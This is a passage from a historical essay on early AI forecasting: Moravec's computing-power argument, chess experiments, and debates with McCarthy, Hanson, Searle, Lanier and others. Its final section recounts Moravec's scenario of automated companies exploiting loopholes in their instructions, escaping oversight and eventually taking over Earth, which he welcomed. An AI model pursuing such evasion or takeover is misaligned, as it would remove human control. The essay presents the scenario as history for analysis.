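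Moravec thought faster computers had caused the move to learning. He argued that at 1 MIPS only carefully hand-written code is efficient enough to work, while at 100 MIPS a program can weigh so many possibilities that a learning procedure sets its parameters better than a programmer could. His explanation is plausible, but Sphinx II needed a suitable statistical method and hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers, as well as 115 MIPS of computing power.

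### The big freeze

Moravec cited the history of AI's computers to explain why the field had disappointed for so long. By his account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, a stagnation he called the big freeze.

In the late 1950s the few AI centres used some of the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which provided "a good fraction of a MIPS". In the 1960s they moved to machines that cost a few million dollars and ran at about the same speed. They spent most of the 1970s on the PDP-10, at just under 1 MIPS. Many groups bought $100,000 VAX computers in the early 1980s and $10,000 Sun workstations a few years later, both of which ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was as fast. Over thirty years, hardware progress had given AI researchers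 lower prices and more machines, but little more speed on each machine.

There was little point in buying cheaper computers, so the speed available to AI programs finally began to rise. It reached about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, roughly doubling each year. Over the same years robots drove across country and personal computers began to take dictation. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and at 1 MIPS it would have taken nearly five years.

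EQP is a good example of hardware making a result possible. The freeze as a whole is harder to interpret. Moravec had figures for computer speed but only a general impression that AI performance had stalled and then recovered. If researchers before the late 1980s lacked good learning methods, or enough recorded speech and scanned text for programs to learn from, AI would also have stalled until about 1990 and then improved. The histories of hardware and AI performance share one turning point, and many other things changed at about that time.

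Slow progress in AI may also have been one reason researchers had slow computers. In Moravec's own account, the first reasoning and translation programs performed so poorly that AI lost its appeal to sponsors, and by 1970 the field looked even less promising. Funding shrank, and researchers kept their ageing machines.

The freeze is also a problem for forecasts based on the price curve. Computing per dollar rose steeply for thirty years, but AI programs ran no faster. A forecaster who applied the curve to AI in 1960 would have wrongly expected three decades of rapid progress, even if Moravec was right that performance follows hardware. In his argument, performance depends on the computing a program actually gets, which is determined by budgets as well as prices.

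### Chess, where both sides were measured

The hardware freeze did not hold back chess programmers, because IBM, Control Data, Cray and other companies lent them their best machines for the free advertising that winning programs brought. Chess advanced while vision and reasoning stalled, as we would expect if hardware was holding AI back. This comparison is stronger evidence than the freeze alone, although chess also had regular tournaments and a clear way to tell whether a change had improved a program, which could also have helped it advance.

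Even here, speed did not fully explain performance. In the late 1950s two IBM programs ran on the same model of computer, the 704. The chess program "played atrociously", according to Moravec, but Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned how to score positions, beat the champion of Connecticut.

Chess has a common scale of performance in the Elo rating, which a player gains or loses according to results against other rated players. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the formula that rating bodies now use. A player rated x points above an opponent should score, on average, the fraction

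1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the available points. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of just under 76 per cent. Masters start at about 2200 and grandmasters at 2500, and in 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, stood above 2800.

Chess programs search through possible moves and replies, then score the positions they reach. Programmers call a move by one side a ply. If each side always had ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and six plies would mean a million. Each extra ply multiplies the work, and faster hardware lets a program look more plies ahead in the same time.

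Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, a creator of the Unix operating system, measured how much searching deeper improved a chess program's play. His chess computer Belle worked by brute force, examining every line of play to a set depth, whereas a person would consider only a few promising ones. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle examined 200 positions a second as pure software and about 160,000 after its makers moved the work into special circuits. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* gives the finished machine's cost as $17,000.

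In an experiment published in 1982, Thompson made Belle play against itself. The two sides were identical except that one searched a ply deeper, so only depth could explain a difference in results. He ran 20-game matches for depths from 3 to 8 plies. Regan describes the result as a steady gain of about 200 Elo points per extra ply. Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon then ran a larger set of matches, up to 9 plies, and found that the gains shrank beyond a depth of 7.

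Twenty games is a small sample. Two more wins for the stronger side would raise an estimate of 200 points to more than 300. Heinz later played 17,150 games for *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, with more than 1,000 in every match, and confirmed the diminishing returns with 95 per cent confidence.

Thompson's figure converts easily into a gain per unit of computing. A standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the result leaves each extra ply costing about six times as much work as the one before. The gain from ten times the computing is then

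200 / log₁₀ 6 ≈ 257 Elo points.

The Deep Blue team at IBM used a similar rule when planning the hardware to beat Kasparov. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the team's figure of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed. Belle had earned a rating just above 2200 in the early 1980s, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle. By the team's rule, that speedup adds about 620 points to Belle's rating and gives roughly 2820, close to Kasparov's level.

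Researchers measured the link between hardware and chess performance by controlled experiment about sixteen years before Moravec's paper. Engineers then used a similar rule to decide what to build.

#### What the chess trend could predict

The rule still allowed large disagreements. In 1990 Hans Berliner, who built the chess machine HiTech at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues concluded from a long series of games between versions of their program that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. That same year, Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, whose machine Deep Thought became Deep Blue, projected that searching 14 or 15 plies would bring a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between these forecasts.

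Moravec's chart of chess playing strength against search depth is close to a straight line for most of its length. It shows a later version of Deep Thought at 11 plies with a rating of about 2700. Two more plies at Ken Thompson's early rate would have raised the rating to 3100, but the chart shows Deep Blue, at 13 plies, between 2700 and 2750, well below the line.

That last point may be partly due to bad luck, because top machines played so few serious games. Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 against Kasparov in 1996 and 3½ out of 6 in 1997. With Kasparov rated at 2800, those results correspond to ratings of about 2680 and 2860. IBM had improved the machine between the matches, but six games are too few to show by how much. Regan also rated the machine by the quality of its moves, and his estimate for the second match was 2850, plus or minus 190 points.

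Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a simpler forecast in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend, which passed Kasparov's rating in 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). The forecast had the right year, although that depended on a match that Deep Blue won by a single point.

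Russell and Norvig plotted ratings against calendar years, so their method didn't need hardware figures or an estimate of the brain's computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard their forecast as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which did badly, and suggest that it worked because it had a specific target on a widely accepted measure. Moravec's target, a machine with general human abilities, had no such measure.

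### Deep Blue as a check on the brain estimate

Moravec used chess for a second purpose, to support his estimate that a human brain is worth 100 million MIPS. He first worked out what speed an ordinary computer would need to play as Deep Blue did. Chess programs on general-purpose machines used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so

200,000,000 positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second,

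or about 3 million MIPS. This applied only when Deep Blue was playing chess. For any other purpose it was worth about a thousand MIPS.

Deep Blue's three million MIPS was about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain, yet it played chess about as well as Kasparov. Moravec suggested that Kasparov's brain was only 1/30 efficient at chess because brains did not evolve for the game. He called this plausible and concluded that the match supported his extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain.

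The argument is circular. Let D be Deep Blue's chess speed, B the power of Kasparov's brain and e the efficiency with which he uses it for chess. If the two play equally well,

D = e × B.

The match gives a value for D, Deep Blue's computing power, but Moravec had no independent measurement of e, Kasparov's efficiency at chess. He got 1/30 by dividing D by B, the estimate of the brain's computing power that he wanted to check. Any other value of B would fit the match equally well with a different e. Moravec's own 1988 figure of 10 million MIPS gives an efficiency of about 1/3, and the 10 billion MIPS that Sandberg got by counting nerve signals gives about 1/3,000. Nobody knows enough about how brains play chess to rule out any of these.

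At best, the match would show that B was at least 3 million MIPS, since Kasparov cannot use more than his whole brain. But even this requires that no smaller computer could play as well, because Moravec defined a brain's MIPS rating by the smallest general-purpose machine able to do the same things. Thompson and colleagues cite a later estimate that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 100-megahertz Intel 486 chip from 1994. Such a chip completes at most one instruction per clock tick, so it runs at under 100 MIPS. By Moravec's definition, Kasparov's chess was therefore worth less than 100 MIPS, and his efficiency was below one in a million. The 3 million MIPS figure mostly reflected how chess programmers worked in 1997.

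### Hanson's exchange with Moravec

Hanson raised two objections in March 1998. The first concerned the big freeze, Moravec's claim that the computing power available to AI programs barely changed between 1960 and 1990. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, the field could have advanced faster by giving supercomputers to a few people and dismissing the rest. Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If progress depended instead on the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine had been over those years. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of parallel processors, before 1990.

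Moravec answered that AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer. A minor reason they went without one was that John McCarthy and others thought it unnecessary. Nearly all supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and the ones that ran chess programs were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

While on sabbatical at the Connection Machine's manufacturer in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. Because the processors exchanged data slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. By his account, the machines that AI laboratories received sat mostly idle.

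Moravec calculated that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of AI sites and giving it to the rest would have multiplied each remaining researcher's computing by 100, a gain worth about seven years. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic it would still have been worth doing, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each of them with ten times as much.

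Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields, which were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had long avoided these because they believed processing speed was the main obstacle there. They had chosen fields where they thought the obstacle was giving programs enough knowledge about the world, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount that had to be encoded. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect ability in those fields to follow hardware, and Moravec's examples showed only that performance tracks speed in fields where speed was already thought to matter.

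Moravec replied that the researchers who concentrated on knowledge had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence through copying the conscious surface of human thought. Most everyday intelligence, he said, is unconscious and needs both vast computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He thus conceded part of the point, that knowledge matters too. Hanson asked whether the claimed link between performance and hardware might fail when it came to acquiring those terabytes. Moravec did not answer this directly. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous computers, but said that computing power determined the pace of progress "under current circumstances".

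Four days later he sent the simple model that gave human-level AI in year 20. Its results reduce to one formula. If each researcher has k times the usual computing, AI arrives in year

20 − log₂ k.

Dismissing seven-eighths of the researchers and giving their machines to the rest makes k equal to 8 and moves the date to year 17. The number of researchers matters only to his condition that those who remained could make every necessary discovery in time.

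Hanson wanted this condition turned into an equation. He asked for a production function, which in economics is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Here it would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of machine speed and number of researchers. A common form is

R = A × C^a × N^b,

where R is the rate of discovery, C the computing per researcher, N the number of researchers and A a constant. The exponents a and b say how much each input matters. Halving the staff and doubling everyone's computing multiplies R by 2^(a−b), so the swap speeds up research if a is larger than b and slows it down otherwise.

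Moravec's position depended on a large value of a. His doubt that ten people could ever do enough trial and error implied that b was not small either. He had no estimate of either exponent, and he could not have derived one from the big freeze, because computing per researcher hardly changed in those years while the number of researchers grew, and nobody had measured the output.

### Later measurements

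Thompson and colleagues came closer to what Hanson had asked for. They collected records of computing and performance in five fields and estimated how much performance improved, on average, for each tenfold increase in computing. Moravec had said that one of these fields, oil exploration, was also unaffected by the freeze but that its results were kept secret.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Share of variation explained | Data points |
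|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 |
| US weather forecasts, three days ahead | Temperature error | −0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | Similarity to the true shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85%, after removing a time trend | 33 |

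In all five fields, steady improvement needed exponential growth in computing. In chess, each tenfold increase in computing corresponded to a gain of 242 points, close to the 257 implied by Ken Thompson's early experiments with Belle. The computing that chess programs used grew by 38 per cent a year between 1957 and 2019, or tenfold about every seven years. This growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year.

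Better programming may have contributed more than the remainder, because programs improved over the same sixty years as hardware. An analysis that includes only computing attributes to computing any gain that happened at the same time, and the authors accept that their figure for computing implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to exploit it. The 12 per cent of variation left over in chess measures how far programs scatter around the fitted line.

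Direct comparisons of old and new programs point to a much larger contribution from software. Regan describes a match in which a current program on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old one running on hardware fifty times faster. He explains that each extra ply once multiplied the work by about six, and that newer methods of deciding which moves to examine less deeply reduced that factor to less than two. Searching ten plies deeper takes 60 million times as much work at a factor of six, but about a thousand times as much at a factor of two.

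Progress in Go also depended on both hardware and ideas. Duch told Moravec in 1998 that the right structure for a program was fairly easy to find in chess and much harder to find in Go. Thompson and colleagues found that computing explained only about half of the variation in the strength of Go programs. The programs improved markedly after a new search method appeared in 2006. When AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing as Deep Blue.

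The evidence for the other rows varies in strength. Weather forecasting has the best evidence of cause and effect, because the US forecasting agency tests whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before it asks for a bigger computer. As in Belle's matches, the method stays fixed while the computing changes. But numerical weather forecasting solves equations of physics and would not usually count as AI. The protein result rests on only five systems, because hardly any of the about 200 papers reviewed reported how much computing they had used.

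The oil result is the least convincing. The authors planned to study four companies but kept only BP, dropping two for lack of data and one for implausible figures. They estimate that a tenfold increase in computing raises the drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, and that the rate falls by 14 points a year if computing stays fixed. BP's computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. If the estimates were right, each effect alone would have moved the success rate by more than 200 points over that period, in opposite directions, although the rate can only lie between 0 and 100%.

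The study uses a production function close to the one above, but it does not answer Hanson's question. It estimates an exponent for computing and puts labour into the unexplained remainder, on the grounds that staff numbers changed little in comparison. It also measures how well finished systems perform, whereas Hanson wanted to know how fast researchers make the discoveries that lead to them. Researchers have since fitted similar curves, called scaling laws, to the prediction errors of language models.

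Each field in the table also has its own measure of success, and Elo points can't be converted into degrees of temperature. Moravec dealt with this by picturing human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks. In this picture, computing power was a flood that had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within half a century. The chess results gave him good evidence of how fast the water was rising at one spot, but he had no measurements of the peaks' height and had to rely on his estimate of the brain's computing power.

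## Why leading AI researchers thought hardware was not the obstacle

Many of the AI researchers Moravec hoped to persuade thought their field was progressing slowly because it lacked ideas, or lacked knowledge in a form that programs could use. They thought faster computers would supply neither. If they were right, even an accurate price curve could not be used to predict when human-level machines would arrive.

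### McCarthy's comments of 1976

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, answered Moravec's essay within three weeks in a list of nine short remarks, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. In the first, he doubted that existing ideas were adequate for human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power. He then added that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Together, these claims imply that more processing power was neither sufficient nor necessary for human-level intelligence, and that the obstacle was programming.

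Moravec later described the view that hardware was not the obstacle as the orthodoxy of the time. McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, and a chart of computing power can't predict when breakthroughs like theirs will happen. In his earlier essay, Moravec complained of "scientific snobbery" among the field's leaders. In his view, they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, hoping to discover the laws of intelligence first and expecting the engineering to be trivial afterwards. He thought rocket pioneers would have got nowhere if they had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

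McCarthy's second remark was a concession. The shortest path to AI, he wrote, might well include the millionfold increase in power that Moravec proposed.

His last remark contained a practical test. Moravec had claimed that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and that only weak computers kept them from using these solutions. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to show what would follow if it were true. Moravec had treated human vision as about 1,000 layers of simple operations, each covering an image of a million pixels. His laboratory's PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so a complete analysis of one picture would take

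1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to prove it on a single picture by leaving the machine running overnight.

Faster hardware only shortens the time a correct program takes to finish. If speed had been the only obstacle in 1976, someone could have written a program that saw as people do, but slowly. Nobody had one, because nobody knew which operations to apply.

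Moravec's essay gave a partial answer. He argued that more computing power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest improvements. At 44 hours a picture, they could test a scheme on only about 200 pictures a year, and a program that had to learn from a million pictures would run for 5,000 years. Memory was also a problem, because a million-pixel picture with nine bits per pixel would have nearly filled the PDP-10's memory of about 9.4 million bits.

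Moravec also observed that programmers can save effort by writing programs that run more slowly. A program in Lisp, the high-level language that AI researchers favoured, was much easier to write than one in machine code, but needed 10 to 100 times as much computing when the machine interpreted it line by line. Faster hardware would therefore let researchers try ideas without first making them efficient. This is a better argument than the claim about known solutions, because it explains how computing power could help people find the missing ideas. It also fits McCarthy's concession, but neither man could say how much time the extra power would save.

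### Knowledge as the bottleneck

Other researchers thought that programs mainly lacked knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions are true, draw this conclusion". MYCIN, a Stanford program, used several hundred such rules to recommend treatments for blood infections. A faster computer would have applied the same rules sooner without adding any medical knowledge.

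The best-known attempt to remove this bottleneck was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Expert systems failed on questions a child could answer, so his team set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language that a computer could reason with.

On this theory, the waiting time depends on people. If a program needs K units of knowledge, and n people each encode r units a year, then

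T = K / (n × r).

The formula has no term for the price of computing. Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that everyday intelligence draws on terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Someone typing five characters a second for eight hours a day, 240 days a year, enters about 35 million characters a year. At one byte per character, one terabyte would take that person nearly 30,000 years, or a staff of 1,000 about 29 years. If Moravec's estimate was even roughly right, typing in the knowledge was hardly practical, and a machine would have to gather most of it itself.

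Włodzisław Duch, who commented on Moravec's paper a month after Hanson, was surprised by its emphasis on speed. As an example of speed achieving little, he cited the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government effort launched in 1982 to build computers specialised for logical reasoning. He listed problems that he thought speed and memory would not solve, including how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and whether an intelligent machine needs a body.

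Duch also did not think that imitating the brain would avoid these problems. Researchers could simulate a few neurons accurately or many neurons crudely, and the crude ones could not do the same job. They also did not know many of the connections between brain structures, or what those structures did. He said that speed and the right structure were both necessary.

The Fifth Generation is a useful case because its engineers directly improved the speed of reasoning, in a field where researchers thought knowledge was the bottleneck. But it doesn't refute Moravec, who reckoned that even the supercomputers of the 1980s fell far short of the brain and so would have expected any machine of that decade to disappoint. The weakness of this defence is that it excuses every failure until hardware matches the brain. Before then, we would expect much the same results whether computing power is the only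 obstacle or one of several.

### Moravec's answers

Moravec had three main replies to the people who thought hardware was not the obstacle. One, which he also gave Hanson, was that they had copied only conscious thought. He aimed it at McCarthy and at Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first reasoning programs. He pointed to mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across country by 1998, with what he considered the processing power of an insect. This was fair evidence about perception and movement, but driving requires little of the everyday knowledge that Lenat was trying to encode.

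His second reply was that if evolution had produced intelligence several times without any understanding, engineers should not need a unique stroke of genius to do the same. In 1976 he had described clever behaviour in octopuses, crows, dolphins, elephants and apes. The octopus is the most striking case because its brain forms a ring around its gullet, and its last common ancestor with humans was something like a hydra, with only a simple net of nerves.

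By 1998 he had turned this into a plan in which four decades of robot development would retrace, very coarsely, 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, ten million times as fast. He was encouraged that evolution had reached each stage through small steps, each useful in itself. He thought human engineers could find such steps too, and could "cheat" by looking at the biological answers. He hoped robots would have the abilities of a lizard by 2010.

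The evolutionary argument is good evidence that intelligence is possible and that a gradual route to it exists, but much weaker evidence about timing. Moravec based the ten-millionfold speedup on the progress machines had already made. They had only reached the level of insects, so he had to assume that later stages would go as quickly as the early ones.

In his third reply, Moravec asked Duch whether a mouse, whose brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence. He estimated that AI researchers had worked with computers a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain, so he thought it unreasonable to blame their failures on bad ideas.

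The mouse shows that a brain can be too small, but it doesn't show that a large brain is enough for intelligence. Moravec had reported that elephants have brains about six times human size and killer whales about seven times. He accepted the implication that modern man was "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet". McCarthy replied that modern man probably is. If McCarthy was right, several species have far more brain tissue than humans but less intelligence, so intelligence must depend on how the tissue is organised as well as how much there is.

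### Kurzweil's critics

Kurzweil's larger readership brought him critics from outside AI research, who objected to different steps of his argument. The philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil forecast about computing power and what computers would do with it, but objected that computation is not understanding.

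Searle asked readers to imagine a man in a closed room who knows nothing about chess. People pass him symbols, and he uses a rule book to choose which symbols to pass back. He does not know that the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, but with a good enough book he wins. Searle concluded that the man does not understand chess, so a computer that only follows a program does not either. He compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which cannot digest a pizza. In his view, more computing power did not bring anyone closer to a conscious machine.

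Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in Searle's Chinese room was only one part of a system, like a computer's central processor, and that the whole system did the understanding. He pointed out that no single neuron in his own head understood English either. He added that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, and that he was proposing to re-create what the brain does. Searle replied that Kurzweil was blurring the difference between behaving as if conscious and being conscious. He argued that neither the man nor the whole computer has any way to get from the symbols to their meaning.

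Moravec (1999) defended Kurzweil's position in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He estimated that a person following such rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper.

Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, but the forecast does not depend on who is right. Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it understood chess. Searle's objection matters a great deal to someone who hopes to live on as software, which was one of Kurzweil's promises, but it has little bearing on worries about what capable machines might do.

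Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the forecast in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He rejected the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed. He noted that a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files ten years earlier, but the same job took all night on his new, far faster laptop.

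One reason he gave was that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Another was that different parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of his hard disk, for example, had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. He added that large programs accumulate old code that programmers dare not remove, and that a small fault can stop a whole program. He conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, but saw no evidence that faster hardware would overcome the remaining problems without new intellectual achievements.

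He also doubted that programmers could escape the problem by letting software evolve, as Moravec hoped. More than ten years of such experiments had produced some impressive isolated results but had not made software better in general.

Kurzweil's reply, *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, reported that teams of three or four people at his companies did in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while computing per dollar doubled every year. At those rates, hardware would improve a millionfold and programming tenfold over the 20 years that Moravec's simple model allowed for reaching the brain's level. Kurzweil's figures therefore support Lanier's complaint that software lagged far behind hardware.

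Lanier's evidence, however, came mostly from software that people write line by line. Speech recognition, one of the exceptions he conceded, already relied on programs that learned from recordings. Faster hardware could improve the results of such programs as well as their speed.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, reviewed Kurzweil's next book, *The Singularity Is Near*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In the review, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), he challenged the inference from more powerful hardware to successful AI. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He was unconvinced by McDermott's case against machines that repeatedly improve themselves. But he defended Kurzweil's route, in which engineers reach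 human-level AI by emulating a brain, only as one plausible scenario. He offered another in which programs quite unlike humans reach that level first, in virtual worlds.

Kurzweil had a theory about software, and complained that Searle had ignored it. He expected scientists to work out how the brain is organised by examining it in microscopic detail, and engineers to copy the design. But *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traces his date of 2045 for the singularity largely to hardware trends and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

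Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in a magazine article that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he thought people could get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought that understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. The price curve did not measure how well anyone understood the brain, although Kurzweil could reply that better scanners and computers would speed up neuroscience.

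### What later systems showed

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, summarises its claim that throughout the history of AI, methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that exploit human knowledge. The successful methods are search, as in chess programs, and learning, in which a program improves from data or experience. Sutton found the lesson bitter because researchers naturally want to build in what they know. This helps at first, but programs that discover things for themselves gain more as computers improve.

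Albanie had learned the lesson in his own work at Oxford, where he spent months designing computer vision systems with built-in assumptions about images. In early 2021 a simpler system beat his approach because its makers had used vastly more computing to train it. This is only one example, but Moravec and the knowledge school disagreed about cases like it, and the result supports Moravec's view.

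Ideas mattered as well as hardware. Both systems in Albanie's story were neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Researchers had needed decades to make these networks work well. They had to find a practical method for training networks with many layers, one that came into wide use after 1986, and then better ways to arrange the layers. Google researchers published the transformer, the arrangement behind most large language models, only in 2017. Sutton's claim is about which ideas keep improving results as computing grows, and researchers still have to find those ideas. Later researchers have measured how much such ideas reduced the computing needed for a given result.

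Moravec did not foresee which ideas would succeed. In 1998 he told Sandberg that robots would do much better with learning systems more specialised than neural nets. In 1976 McCarthy had read Moravec's essay as making an argument for neural nets, and dismissed that argument because engineers need not copy what evolution happened to produce. His reasoning was sound but did not help in choosing a method.

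McCarthy's doubt about existing ideas has held up well. A billion times the speed of a PDP-10 is about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one high-end AI chip can now do, and nobody has got human-level intelligence by running the programs of 1976 on such a chip. His other claim, that the computers of 1976 might have been enough, was a poor guide to research. Nobody can prove it false, because someone might yet find a far more efficient program, as chess programmers did when they matched Kasparov's strength on an ordinary 1994 processor. But that processor was still many times faster than a PDP-10, and the programs that now hold conversations and recognise pictures were developed with much more computing power.

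The knowledge school correctly believed that a capable machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but expected people to enter it by hand. Language models instead learn it from huge collections of text. This replaced much of the labour in the formula for T with computing, so progress came to depend on hardware in fields where the school had thought hardware hardly mattered. Moravec had expected the data to come from a commercial robot industry, but much of it came from the web.

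McCarthy's concession that the shortest path might include a millionfold increase in computing power fits the outcome better than anything else the two men wrote in 1976. Researchers needed both that power and ideas that the essay did not contain. A price curve can show roughly when a method that needs a given amount of computing becomes affordable. In 1998 nobody knew which method would work or how much computing it would need, so a researcher could accept everything on Moravec's chart and still reasonably expect human-level machines to be centuries away.

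## From brain-equivalent machines to danger: the warnings and how they were received

Whether machines that match people would do harm depends on what they try to do, who controls them and whether people can correct a mistake in time. The date when computing power reaches the brain's does not determine any of these. In the 1990s, writers who accepted much the same curve drew opposite conclusions from it, and the two men best known for drawing it looked forward to such machines.

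### What the chart makers hoped for

Moravec had been content with the idea of machine successors since the 1970s. His argument for them in *Mind Children* (1988) starts from the fact that people pass on culture as well as genes, and that libraries and computers hold a growing share of that culture. Culture still depended on humans, but he expected that to end once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. Human DNA, he wrote, would then "find itself out of a job". He also thought that too much of what a person learns dies with the body, and that a mind that could keep adapting might last indefinitely. By 1992 the book had appeared in German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

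Moravec went into more detail in 1995, when the science-fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed him for *Superhumanism*, an article in *Wired*. He forecast robots that could repair cars by about 2010, learn from their own performance by 2020 and plan ahead by 2030. By about 2040, he expected robots to do every job at least as well as people. He also expected fully automated companies to pay a tax large enough to support everybody from birth.

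Platt asked whether such companies would look for loopholes in their instructions, as human ones do. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable. He said laws built into the machines would have to make legal companies suppress rogue ones and force oversized companies to split up, and he called this work the most important thing humanity would ever do. It could still fail, he said, if companies moved factories and research into space and one of them went out of business, leaving its research division running with nobody in charge. Competition would make these machines more and more capable until they wanted the Earth for their own purposes. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

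Moravec put the probability of his forecast at 50 per cent or more, and another writer could have published the same story as a warning. But when Platt called the ending our demise, Moravec disagreed. He saw the robots as a continuation of humanity, no more a threat to us than children are to their parents. He also expected them to recreate their human ancestors in simulation. Moravec and his critics could have agreed on what would happen and still disagreed about whether it was a disaster.

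Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's ideas. Later writers have made Moravec sound blunter than he was. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) attributes to him the statement that displacement by robots is "the best thing we could hope for", but in the interview those words are Platt's summary of Moravec's position.

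Kurzweil expected people to join the machines. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that Kurzweil described a utopia in which humans became one with robotic technology and lived almost for ever. There would then be no separate population of machines to fear. Kurzweil also acknowledged the dangers. He reprinted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people in a bombing campaign as the "Unabomber", about losing control to machines. He gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of optimism.

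Some readers were mainly interested in the potential benefits. In 1999 D. Lloyd Jarmusch wrote to the journal that had published Moravec's paper to ask how best to achieve "virtual immortality". His letter appears in the peer commentary.

### Where Vinge and Bostrom found the danger

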